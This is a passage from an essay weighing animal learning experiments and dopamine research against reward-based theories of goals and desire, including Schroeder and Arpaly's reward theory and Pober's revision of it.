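The fourth axiom is independence, which people violate in the Allais paradox. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, found that monkeys violate it too. If we take the probabilities at face value, no reward function has an expected return that ranks the gambles as these monkeys do. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues explain the violations by probability weighting, meaning that the monkeys treat some chances as larger or smaller than they are. A defender of reward could say that the monkeys are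 trying to maximise reward but misjudge the odds, which would put the fault in their beliefs rather than their goals. But we cannot tell from their choices alone whether they misjudge the odds or judge them correctly and simply like some kinds of risk more than others.

### Learning a maze for nothing

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions, once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, a second group never did, and a third group found food only from the eleventh day onward.

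The rats with daily food made fewer and fewer wrong turns, while the rats without food improved only a little. The third group did no better than the second until it found food, but the next day its errors fell to about the level of the rats that had found food all along. The third group had apparently been learning the maze for ten days without showing it, which Tolman called latent learning.

Temporal-difference learning from food alone would not produce such a sudden improvement. In its simplest form, it carries value back one step per run, which is why the tone in the first example gained no value until the second trial. The first of the 14 junctions would therefore gain value only after many runs. Some versions carry value back faster, but they would also strengthen any wrong turns the rat made on the eleventh day.

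The experimenters took the rats out of the maze when they reached the end, which could count as a reward during the first ten days. This may explain why the rats without food improved slightly. It does not explain why one meal made such a difference, unless the rats already knew how to reach the food. Latent learning therefore counts against Meehl's "Strong Law", which says that animals learn nothing without a reinforcer.

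Dopamine may be involved in this kind of learning too. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, taught rats that one neutral cue followed another before either was linked to food. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum correlated with errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later with errors in predicting reward. If this is right, part of what neuroscientists call a reward prediction error is an error in predicting what will happen next, whether or not it is rewarding.

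### The spoiled pellet

Latent learning shows that rats know more than their past rewards would have taught them. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats use their knowledge of what a lever delivers when they press it.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. Pellets of another kind arrived from time to time whatever the rats did.
2. With the lever out of reach, one group ate the kind of pellet it had worked for and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. The other group became ill after eating the free kind.
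3. The lever came back, but no pellets of either kind arrived.

Rats pressed less if they had fallen ill after eating the kind of pellet they had worked for. Both groups had pressed for food, eaten both kinds of pellet and been ill, so general sickness can't explain the difference. The third step has to take place without food, because rats that tasted the pellet after pressing could learn from experience that pressing now has a nasty result.

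A rat that relied on stored values would fail this test. Suppose that training has given pressing a value of 0.9. Model-free learning changes this number only when the rat presses and something follows. The rat has not pressed since it fell ill, so the number is still 0.9, and the rat should press as eagerly as before. Model-based learning works out the value afresh:

value of pressing = chance that pressing brings a pellet × present worth of a pellet

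If pressing the lever has a 0.9 chance of producing a pellet and a pellet is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.9. After the illness a pellet might be worth −1, so pressing would be worth −0.9, and the rat can work this out before it touches the lever.

Many laboratories now use a gentler version with two actions. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a design in which rats learn to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The experimenters then let the rats have as much as they like of one food, and afterwards offer both levers without giving any food. The rats mostly press the lever that used to deliver the other food. Each rat serves as its own comparison, and a rat that was merely less hungry would press both levers less.

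The effect of devaluation depends on practice. In 1982 Adams reported that rats which had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats which had earned 500 carried on pressing. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes the difference as one of memory, since an animal has the goal in mind when it performs a goal-directed action but not when it performs a habit.

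This is a difficulty for the constitutive claim. The rat that has earned 500 pellets keeps working for food it would refuse to eat. Yet if having a goal were just acting on values learned from past reward, that rat would be our best example of an animal with a goal.

### Belief and desire

A rat that wants pellets also has to believe that pressing brings them. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson tested this with contingency degradation. Suppose a press brings a pellet one time in twenty, and pellets never come otherwise. The experimenter then changes the feeder so that each second without a press has the same chance of bringing a pellet. Food follows presses as often as before, but pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely. Animals then press less, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* recounts.

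A simple law of effect does not predict this, because food still follows presses. But the test is less decisive than devaluation, because a learner could lose its preference for pressing without having any beliefs about causes. If it stored one value for pressing and another for waiting, the two values would eventually become equal.

Dickinson and Balleine count an action as goal-directed only if it passes both tests. It must depend on a belief that the action brings about the outcome and on a desire for that outcome. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* shows why both are required. Rats in the study received a drug that can disrupt memories when an animal recalls them. They still responded to changes in the value of the food, but responded less to changes in whether pressing a lever produced it. They may have approached the lever because they associated it with food, without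 believing that pressing it would produce any.

The desire has to be learned as well. In 1992 Balleine trained rats to press for food when they were not hungry, then made them hungry and tested them without giving them any food. Hunger made them press more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning. When a rat decides whether to work for a food, it seems to rely on its memory of how good the food was in that state.

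Incentive learning provides a different kind of support for the causal claim. Reward signals can strengthen a response, but eating a food while hungry can also teach a rat how much that food is worth, which changes what the rat will do for it later. The rat can then act on its desire for the food in a test where no food arrives to strengthen the response.

### Does planning rescue reward?

Model-based learning passes the devaluation test, so a defender of reward can say that the rat was maximising reward all along, by planning. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that devaluation refutes reinforcement learning. But to pass the test, the model has to represent the pellet, the fact that pressing brings it, and how much the pellet is worth now. The first two give the rat a belief about an outcome and the third is a desire for it, so the theory passes by including a representation of the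 goal.

An animal could pass the test with less computation. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed that an animal could store which situations usually follow from its present one and weight them by their current value when it has to choose, without imagining each step. But this method still records what is coming as well as how good it is, and an animal that recorded only a total value would still fail the test.

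The reward number can still serve as a measure of how much the rat wants the pellet, but the devaluation test does not show that such a number exists. A rat that only sorted foods into "worth getting" and "not worth getting" would also pass. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, ask whether a goal is a single scalar function that behaviour optimises or something that emerges from many systems. They favour the second answer because needs, places, memories and actions involve different parts of the brain. This does not rule out a single function, since many parts of the brain could contribute to one score, just as many departments contribute to a company's profit.

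Choosing by an outcome's current value also seems to depend less on dopamine than one might expect. In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, rats learned to press two levers, each for a different food. Their dopamine neurons carried an artificial receptor that allowed a drug to quieten the neurons. Under the drug, the rats still pressed less for the devalued food, and the size of this effect did not change significantly (p = 0.146). A small difference may have gone undetected, but the rats could clearly still choose by what they currently wanted.

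### Wanting what was always disgusting

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, describe a case in which the value of something to an animal changed before the animal could learn about the change. They trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid out of the walls. One lever signalled a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth, another signalled a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater, and the third signalled nothing. The rats did not have to press anything. After at least 50 pairings of levers and tastes, they nibbled the sugar lever and backed away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

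Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any salt or sugar. The rats went straight to the salt lever, sniffed it, nibbled it and pushed it down over 1,000 per cent more than on any previous day. They paid no more attention than before to the sugar lever or the third lever. When their salt levels returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

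Stored values predict that the rats should have kept away until they had tasted the salt again and found it good. Robinson and Berridge instead use a formula in which the state of the body alters the stored value r at the moment the cue appears:

present value = r + log κ + γ × value of the next state

When the body is normal, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the salt lever keeps its learned value of, say, −2. If lack of salt raises κ to 50, the logarithm is about 3.9 and the lever's value rises to 1.9 (ignoring the last term). But the third lever had a stored value of about 0, so the same κ would have made it more attractive than the salt lever. The formula therefore works only if κ affects just the salt lever, which requires the rat to remember that this lever meant salt. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and say that the change depended on a sensory memory of saltiness. A reward function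 that took account of the body's needs could also produce the right answer, but it too would require information about which lever went with salt.

The rats' behaviour was not goal-directed in Dickinson's sense, since nibbling the lever got them no salt and they had no reason to believe it would. Robinson and Berridge contrast this with earlier experiments in which rats newly short of salt did not perform the actions they had learned for getting it until they had tasted it again. So a cue's attraction can change at once, while a plan may change only after incentive learning.

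Robinson and Berridge call this attraction "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it both from a considered desire and from "liking", the pleasure of having something. They measure liking by facial reactions, because rats stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at nasty ones. From such measurements, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that dopamine makes cues attractive and produces neither pleasure nor learning. Addiction supports this conclusion. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive, and *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* notes that if dopamine were pleasure, addicts should enjoy their drugs more and be able to take less.

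The stimulation experiments have since made it hard to deny that dopamine helps animals learn, but wanting and liking can still be distinct even if it does. The salt experiment supports only part of this distinction. The rats wanted the salt although they had never enjoyed it, which separates wanting from past liking. But they showed every sign of enjoying the salt when they tasted it later that day, so the experiment does not separate wanting from present liking.

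Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, treats motivation and emotion as two parts of one system. On this theory, we are motivated while we work for a reward we expect, and have an emotion when we get it or miss it. Someone who keeps taking a drug without enjoying it may be acting out of habit, which Rolls thinks involves little emotion. That may be true of some addicts, but habit cannot explain the rats' behaviour, because their only habit was to avoid the lever.

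The role of dopamine in salt appetite is also uncertain. Robinson and Berridge found that when rats short of salt saw the lever, a marker of neural activity increased greatly in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum most closely linked with reward. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in this region did not change salt appetite. That study examined the appetite for salt itself rather than attraction to a cue such as the lever, so the two results may be compatible.

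### Paying to know

In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let two thirsty monkeys choose whether to learn in advance how much water they would get. Each trial ended with a large or a small amount, with equal probability. Looking at one target brought up a symbol that showed which amount was coming, while looking at the other brought up an uninformative symbol. Neither the choice nor the information could change how much water came or when, but both monkeys soon chose the informative target nearly every time. In a later experiment by Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, monkeys even gave up some water to find out sooner.

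The two targets gave the same amount of water on average, so these monkeys were not simply maximising water. They may still have been maximising reward if information was itself rewarding. Chomsky would ask what this adds to saying that the monkeys wanted to know. The answer here comes from dopamine neurons. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka found that the same neurons responded to the prospect of more water and to the prospect of information, which is evidence of a reward signal separate from the choice it is supposed to explain.

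But the signal does not show what the monkeys wanted. They might have chosen the target to know how much water was coming, or to enjoy the good news when it came. The second explanation would have to account for the bad news, which was just as common.

### Repetition without reward

In most of these experiments, the dopamine signal is at least partly related to reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found one that apparently isn't. Their mice poked their noses into a central hole, heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, and went left or right for water depending on the tones. Dopamine in the ventral striatum, near the front, behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, near the back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording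 site, and it hardly responded to the water.

Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the signal in the tail is an action prediction error:

action prediction error = action taken − how strongly the situation predicted that action

If a mouse goes left half the time when it hears low tones, the error each time it goes left is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left 95 per cent of the time, the error falls to 0.05. The dopamine signal likewise shrank as the mice learned, and it grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual tones. It did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than the mice expected.

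The signal also affected learning. When the experimenters stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice made a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to make that choice after that kind of sound. Stimulation when the mice received the reward had no such effect. In another experiment, 9 mice that had lost the dopamine neurons serving this region learned more slowly than 5 normal mice, and never became as good at the task.

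A system that only repeats past actions can't learn where the water is. In a computer model, such a system kept choosing left and right at random. When Greenstreet and colleagues added a system that learned from reward, the two together learned faster than the reward system alone, and repetition gradually took over. This would explain why Adams's rats kept pressing after 500 pellets, even though the pellets had become disgusting. The error that trains the repetition system contains no term for the outcome, so it doesn't change when the outcome gets worse. Reward was still needed at the start to make the rats press often.

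Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum may work in this way. That goes well beyond their evidence, and they note that dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats. But even if they are right only about the tail, some dopamine signals that shape behaviour are not reward signals, and an animal can come to do something more often simply by doing it.

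### Is there one currency?

A monkey that gives up water for information has compared the two. Many neuroscientists think it does this by giving each option a value on a single scale, a "common currency". *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that some of the same brain regions respond to the worth of money, tastes, smells, attractive faces and beautiful scenery, and that activity in one region tracks the rate at which people exchange money for a look at an attractive face.

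Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that animals normally choose this way. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, is the region most often proposed as the place where the brain stores values. In the experiment that first found value neurons there, the neurons responded weakly to option B when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. This looks more like a preference between two options than a value assigned to B alone. Anything else that affects choice, such as attention or readiness to move, will also correlate with value, so a correlation alone is weak evidence that neurons encode value.

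They propose that animals often learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. In an actor-critic model, the critic predicts reward and computes the errors in its predictions, and the actor uses those errors to adjust its tendency to perform each action. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This is an excellent policy, but you can't tell from those four numbers that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

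People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, in which people learned to pick the better of two options that sometimes won money, and the better of two that sometimes lost it. When they later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the losing one. That makes sense if they had learned to choose one option and avoid the other within each pair, but not if they had learned what each option was worth.

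Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that the currency may be used during learning, before the choice. The actor learned its tendencies from errors computed by the critic, which could compute them only because juice, safety and all other rewards were already on one scale. Hayden and Niv largely concede this about the models. So the two sides agree that an animal could learn using a common currency and then choose without consulting it.

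Sripada goes further and says that a learned policy still conveys information about value, because it specifies which action has the highest expected value. This claim is too strong, because the same policy can be best for many different reward functions. An animal that has only the policy cannot work out from it why the action was worth doing. If the animal falls ill after drinking the juice, nothing in the policy would lead it to stop.

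Sripada also argues that when two systems in the brain favour different options, the brain can use a common currency to settle which system to rely on. Suppose that planning gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a learned policy selects B without giving either option a value. The two outputs are not comparable, but the brain could compare how accurate, fast and effortful each system has been. People do plan more when accuracy earns larger rewards, and in one set of experiments they did so only when planning improved their accuracy. This is good evidence that people weigh the benefits of a way of deciding against the time and effort it takes. It does not show that they then choose between A and B by comparing two values, and Sripada accepts that people who use a rule of thumb often do not.

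Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test for value neurons. If a monkey sees two pictures together for the first time, and each signals 0.1 millilitres of juice, the neurons should respond as they do to a single picture that signals 0.2 millilitres. As far as Hayden and Niv knew in 2021, no one had tried this. A neuron that merely tracked the amount of juice would also pass, so value neurons would have to pass the test with mixtures of different goods too, such as juice and information.

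## Can desires and values be defined by what a reward system does?

If a mouse's desire for cheese is a fact about its reward system, we need to know what makes it a desire for cheese rather than for reward. Timothy Schroeder proposed an answer in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Nomy Arpaly developed it in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to their reward theory, to desire something is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward. Pober explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024) that Schroeder and Arpaly count something as a reward if it triggers reinforcement learning, which makes an animal more likely to repeat what it did.

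Arpaly and Schroeder use the example of Juan, who is learning to dance. His partner moves towards him, he steps back in time, and his partner smiles. On their theory, if Juan's brain responds with a signal that makes him more likely to step back next time, he wanted his partner to smile, or wanted something the smile showed, such as approval. If he wants approval for its own sake, that desire is intrinsic. The theory is about intrinsic desires, because they think we can explain other desires by adding beliefs, such as Juan's belief that a smile shows approval.

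The learning signal depends on how the brain represents what has happened. According to the reward theory, a mouse wants cheese if representing that it has cheese contributes to the signal. If only representing the smell contributes, the mouse wants the smell. The theory can therefore attribute different desires to two mice that get the same rewards and behave the same way. Neither mouse wants the signal itself, since neither represents it. A neuroscientist could want more dopamine signals, but only if the thought of having them contributed to such a signal. So the theory, unlike Morillo's hedonism, does not imply that everyone ultimately wants reward.

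It does not imply the constitutive claim either, because it defines desire by a learning signal, without reference to maximising. A mouse whose brain responds to cheese in the right way wants cheese, even if it never gets any better at finding it. Wanting something also differs from having it as a goal. A man on a diet may want a cake he has no intention of eating. Carruthers thinks many philosophers confuse goals with desires like this one, which involve feelings.

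### Action, pleasure and learning

Many philosophers have held that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn's counterexample was a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he doesn't enjoy it and can give no reason for it. It seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. Arpaly and Schroeder can agree, since on their theory a disposition to act is not enough for desire. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder also objected that intentions and habits move us to act too, so moving us to act cannot be what distinguishes desires.

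Pober mentions a harder version of Quinn's case, in which turning on radios does produce a learning signal in the man's brain but nothing else about him changes. The reward theory now implies that he wants the radios on. In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) describe philosophers who instead conclude from the original case that we desire only what seems good to us in some way. On that view, the signal makes no difference to whether he wants the radios on. This seems more plausible, because the signal would explain why his habit gets stronger, but the habit would still seem just as pointless to him.

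Schroeder rejects theories that define desire by pleasure, partly because people with mild depression seem to lose pleasure in things faster than they stop wanting them. The reviewer replies that the better theories of this kind, such as Smithies's, appeal to the pleasure we feel now when we think about the future. A depressed man who wants his daughter to pass her exams may still be a little pleased by the thought. On Schroeder's own account, pleasure is the sense that more of what we want is happening than we expected. The reviewer points out that this does not fit a pleasantly relaxed mood, or pleasure in something that arrives exactly as expected.

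### Unsatisfied desires and unusual creatures

Schroeder argues that a desire is a standing state, which we have even when we are asleep, so a reward system can treat something as a reward even if that thing has never triggered a signal in the brain. For example, a woman might always have wanted peace between two countries that have been at war since before she was born. On Schroeder's view, her brain is organised so that coming to believe the war was over would contribute to a learning signal. Pober compares such a state to a light bulb, which can be connected to its switch even if no one has ever turned it on.

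The word "contribute" also lets the definition cover a monkey that fully expects its juice. The juice produces no prediction error, but the monkey still wants it. If the juice is worth 1, the error is 1 − 1 = 0 when it comes and 0 − 1 = −1 when it does not. So the juice adds 1 to the error, even though the error is zero when the juice comes.

Creatures without a reward system are more of a problem for this definition. Imagine visitors from another planet who plan for years to keep their children safe and grieve when they die. They are born with all their skills and inclinations, and never learn by reinforcement. We would naturally say that they want their children to live. In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) defends the view that to desire something is to be disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern. On this view, the visitors do want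 their children to live.

Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that they are investigating what desire is in us, much as chemists discovered what water is. Pober calls this approach natural kindism. We begin with what desires typically do, such as cause actions, and look for whatever in the brain does it. Since Pober defines the reward system by what it computes, a creature with a very different brain could have one. But the visitors do not have one even in this sense, so a defender has to say that they have a different kind of state that only resembles desire. That position is coherent, but if the visitors do everything for their children that we do for ours, it is hard to see why a difference in how they learn should matter so much.

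The approach also assumes that one system does most of what desires do. Schroeder thought the reward system did, because he believed its signals teach us, move us to act and normally cause pleasure. But the reviewer notes that 14 per cent of dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain. And when experimenters quietened rats' dopamine neurons with a drug, the rats could still choose the food they currently wanted. Learning, action and pleasure may have largely separate causes. The philosopher Paul Griffiths reached a similar conclusion about emotion, which he thought covered at least two kinds of thing, as "jade" covers two minerals. He recommended that scientists stop using the concept, and a consistent natural kindist might have to recommend the same for desire.

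### Is hunger a desire?

Hunger looks like one of the simplest desires, but it comes and goes, and Schroeder's intrinsic desires are stable. According to the reviewer, he concludes that we want food only as a means to keeping our blood sugar and other such quantities at the right level, which we want for its own sake. The reviewer rightly finds it a stretch to say this of a hungry child reaching for a roll. Children get hungry because their bodies need stable blood sugar, but it doesn't follow that they want stable blood sugar.

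Butlin argued in *Why Hunger Is Not a Desire* (2017) that we should distinguish desires from basic drives such as hunger. His argument draws on incentive learning. Balleine's rats knew that pressing brought food, but when they got hungry they pressed more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. If hunger were a desire for food, it should have combined with that knowledge to make them press more even without this experience. Hunger seems instead to make food more rewarding to eat, and the rat learns from eating it to want it more.

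Someone who thinks hunger is a desire could say that the rats wanted relief from hunger but did not know these pellets would provide it, since they had eaten them only when full. This fits the results, but it requires the rats to have a desire about their own inner state and a belief about how to satisfy it, whereas Butlin's explanation requires only a memory of how good the pellets were.

The experiment is a problem for the reward theory whichever explanation is right. Once a rat is hungry, its reward system would respond more strongly to a pellet than before, so the theory implies that the rat already wants pellets more. Yet it presses no harder, and the amount of reward it expects has not changed yet.

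### What did Homer want?

A reward system calculates how much reward the animal is getting now and how much it can expect next. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with states of the first calculation, while Pober proposes identifying them with states of the second. On Pober's revised theory, desiring something means having a reward system that predicts it will be rewarding, and this prediction shows in how the system responds to signs that the thing is coming. For example, a monkey wants juice if a light that signals juice produces a learning signal.

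Pober tests both theories on Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one on a whim. His mouth waters at the sight of the wrapper, but he finds the bar far too sweet. If his reward system predicted a reward of 5 and received 0, the prediction error is −5.

On the original theory, Homer wanted a certain taste, not a Milky Way, and falsely believed that the bar would have it. On the revised theory, he wanted the bar and it disappointed him. The second description is more natural, as Pober says, although people do sometimes say that a disappointing purchase wasn't really what they wanted. Marge is the opposite case. She expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. The original theory implies that she had wanted frog legs, or something that tastes like them, all along.

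Pober's main argument is that desires make us try to get things, so they must be active before we have them. Received reward comes only when the thing arrives, whereas the prediction of reward is there beforehand. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that a desire can move us through what we have learned from past rewards. Coffee rewarded me yesterday, so today I expect a reward and go to the kitchen. But this reply does not work for the woman who wants peace, because peace has never come and she has had no chance to learn from it. Her case is also hard for the revised theory, because her brain must already connect peace with signs of it, such as talks between the two governments, and it cannot have learned the connection by experiencing peace after talks.

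Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with predictions but rejected the idea because a prediction can be true or false and a desire cannot. Pober answers that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. If the day is cloudy, we should give up the belief, but if we had a machine that controlled the weather, we should use it to satisfy the desire. This explains how a desire's content can be true or false. But the prediction in Homer's brain was about how much reward he would get, and when it proved wrong his brain corrected it, much as one corrects a belief. Nor does every desire depend on such a prediction. A man may want to know how his father died, and want it just as much when he is sure the truth will make him miserable.

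Which theory is right affects how we judge addicts. Suppose a drug gives an addict a reward of 4, but his reward system always predicts 10. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that we are responsible for what we do out of our intrinsic desires. On their theory, the addict's desire accounts for only 4 of the 10 units of force that drive him, so he is less to blame than someone whose desire accounted for all 10. On Pober's theory, the addict's desire does account for all 10, so he loses this excuse, though he may have others. Pober's evidence about addiction comes from Berridge and Robinson, who do not think that the dopamine system predicts reward. The revised theory also has to explain why rats that were short of salt rushed to a lever that had only ever signalled a disgusting taste. If those rats wanted salt, the reward system must be able to predict a reward that nothing in the animal's experience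 has taught it to expect.

### Values, options and intentions

Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, argues more broadly that the mind constantly and automatically rates things as better or worse, which Haas calls valuation, and that these ratings guide what we look at, remember and do. Some of the evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which people shown a different picture to each eye see the two in alternation. People tend to see a picture linked with a reward first or for longer. If one picture is linked with a punishment, they tend to see the other. People are also better at remembering to do something later if they will be paid for it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the reward system, are often worse at this kind of remembering.

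This is good evidence that value influences perception and memory. It is weaker evidence that value does the selecting, since the pictures alternate even if neither has been linked with a reward, and Parkinson's disease affects much more than reward. Haas claims only that valuation guides selection very widely. A single exception would refute the stronger claim that it guides all selection. Haas also doubts that we could test whether valuation is more basic than perception and thought, because we might be able to describe anything the mind does as maximising reward.

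Haas's view gives the constitutive claim less support than one might expect, because Haas defines value relative to what the agent is trying to do. Coffee is valuable in the morning if you want a productive day, but not late at night if you want to sleep. We therefore need to know the goal before we can work out the value. This is still true if wanting to sleep is just giving sleep a high value, because sleep must then have that value relative to some further goal, and at some point we reach a goal that valuation does not explain.

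Sripada, who defends the idea of a common currency in the brain, develops it into a general theory of agency in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025). The abstract of a talk at the University of Oslo, *Human Agent Architecture Has a Valuationist Structure*, gives the central claim that we always act on the basis of value representations. These are roughly numbers for how good or bad each possible response is, and we do not need concepts to have them. Sripada considers the usual explanations in terms of beliefs and desires superficial and incomplete.

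Suppose a woman takes an umbrella because taking it has a value of 6 for her and leaving it has a value of 2. These numbers predict what she will do but don't show why, since they could be the same whether she wanted to stay dry or needed a prop for a play. We could tell which if we knew where the numbers came from. In a later article, Sripada explains that in reinforcement learning an agent's reward function identifies its "intrinsic aims", such as nourishment and safety, and gives each a weight. So the theory does include goals, but they are the aims listed in the reward function, and we cannot infer them from the values of the woman's options.

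The claim that we always act on value representations also seems too strong. A man choosing between forty flats may rule out every flat without a lift, then every flat that costs more than £900 a month, and take the one that is left. He never works out how good any flat is overall. As with competing systems in the brain, Sripada replies that people use value to choose which shortcut to follow. But the man would still choose the flat by following the shortcut, not by representing the flat's value. The later article accordingly makes the more modest claim that the common currency applies very widely but perhaps not everywhere.

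*Beyond Deliberation* (2026) objects that an intention can exclude an option before we work out its value. A woman who has decided to become a surgeon at a particular hospital may ignore an advertisement for a similar job elsewhere, even if she would have valued that job highly. Over the years, her memory of the plan may become more abstract, until she thinks of it simply as becoming a surgeon. The other job then fits her plan and becomes an option, though its value need not have changed. A valuationist could reply that she has learned the value of sticking to plans. That may explain why she has intentions, but what an intention excludes still depends on its content. *Beyond Deliberation* does not reject valuationism altogether. It suggests that an intention can also weaken as the brain replays old disappointments and lowers the value of the plan, without the woman deliberately reconsidering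 it.

### Meat or dairy?

We have to divide up our options before we can give them values. Aronowitz (2025), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of our values lie in how we divide them. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha now thinks it doesn't matter whether she keeps meat and dairy apart. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?", and she still counts days from sunset. If she instead asked whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and in one sense still values parts of her old life.

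Some machines' categories merely reflect their values. Suppose a designer wants a robot to get out of hedge mazes and must choose how it will represent them. The worth of a representation is the expected utility of the best plan the robot can make with it, minus a penalty for using it. A model of every leaf might allow a plan worth 10 but carry a penalty of 6, for a total of 4. A flat map might allow a plan worth 9 with a penalty of 1, for a total of 8, so the designer chooses the map. A robot that trims hedges would need to represent their height as well. We could guess each robot's job from its categories, but we would learn nothing about its goals that was not already in its rewards.

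Aronowitz argues that people are different, because our categories have sources other than our current rewards. Some come from our past, like Masha's, and others from our culture. In one study, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb at that point. Updating all our categories whenever our values change would also take a lot of effort.

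This shows that categories can be independent of current rewards, but not that those categories are values. A Frenchman who still converts prices into francs does not value francs, even if the habit sometimes affects what he buys. Masha's question about lunch could be a leftover of the same kind.

Aronowitz gives a better example in Hamza, who always picks whichever of the options he considers is best for birds. When he buys windows, he considers only whether to get single or double glazing. He knows that a visible coating would protect birds much more, but it does not occur to him to compare windows in this way. If this keeps happening, Aronowitz would say that Hamza only partly cares about birds. That seems right, because caring about something involves noticing what affects it. Suppose a father always picks the restaurant his daughter would like best, out of those he thinks of, but never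 thinks to ask whether she can eat anything there. He cares about her less than his choices suggest.

Aronowitz also thinks that our categories can give us reasons to change our explicit values. Zaid does not care about birds, but he spends so much time with his brother, who does, that he starts to classify things by how they affect birds. On her view, this gives him some reason to start caring, since it is better for his values to be coherent. She admits that this may not be intuitive. If his brother had been a snob, Zaid might have picked up the habit of classifying people by their accents, and it would be odd to say that this gave him a reason to look down on anyone. Aronowitz can reply that he could also restore coherence by dropping the habit, and that we should consider how he acquired it. But then whether he has a reason to change his values seems to depend mostly on where his categories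 came from, rather than on coherence.

### Starting from goals

Aronowitz holds that values can be found in an agent's categories as well as in its rewards. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) instead derive both an agent's categories and its evaluations from its goals. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher who held that we group things together because they serve the same purpose. For example, various objects count as cups because a thirsty person can drink from them.

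Amir and colleagues call a sequence of actions and observations an experience. Because chance affects what happens, an agent's policy determines a probability distribution over possible experiences. They define a goal as a ranking of such distributions from better to worse, with ties allowed. They call each set of tied distributions a telic state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

Suppose there are six routes from your house to the park. If you want only to reach the park, all six are equally good and belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café belong to a different telic state from those that don't. Policies that involve chance are grouped in the same way. If you toss a coin each morning to choose between a route with a café and one without, you will pass a café half the time. Any other policy with the same chance of coffee falls into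 the same telic state, whichever streets it uses. On this account, learning means changing your policy so that the distribution it produces gets closer to those in a telic state you prefer.

Amir and colleagues treat maximising expected reward as one goal among others, in which the agent ranks distributions by the average total reward they bring. This reverses the constitutive claim by making goals basic and reward one way of specifying them. They suggest that a musician may enjoy the intricate patterns in a piece, and that describing her as maximising a number may miss what makes playing attractive to her. They also predict that the brain will represent the motivational side of two experiences differently only if the animal prefers one of them.

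The derivation is less complete than it sounds. Someone who wants coffee and someone trying to avoid it divide the six routes in the same way, so only the ranking determines which group is better. Telic states also leave out some of the description an agent needs. Two routes past the café may be equally good, but a walker has to know which one she is on to know where to turn. Amir and colleagues allow for this by letting a policy depend on the whole history of actions and observations, but that history is a description of the world that does not come from the goal.

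Masha is also a problem for them, although they cite Aronowitz's argument as related. If goals determine which distinctions an agent draws, and Masha no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, she should have stopped sorting her lunches that way. They could say that she must still have some trace of her old goal, but if the only evidence for this goal is the way she sorts her lunches, it cannot also explain the sorting.

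## Where would an animal's reward function come from?

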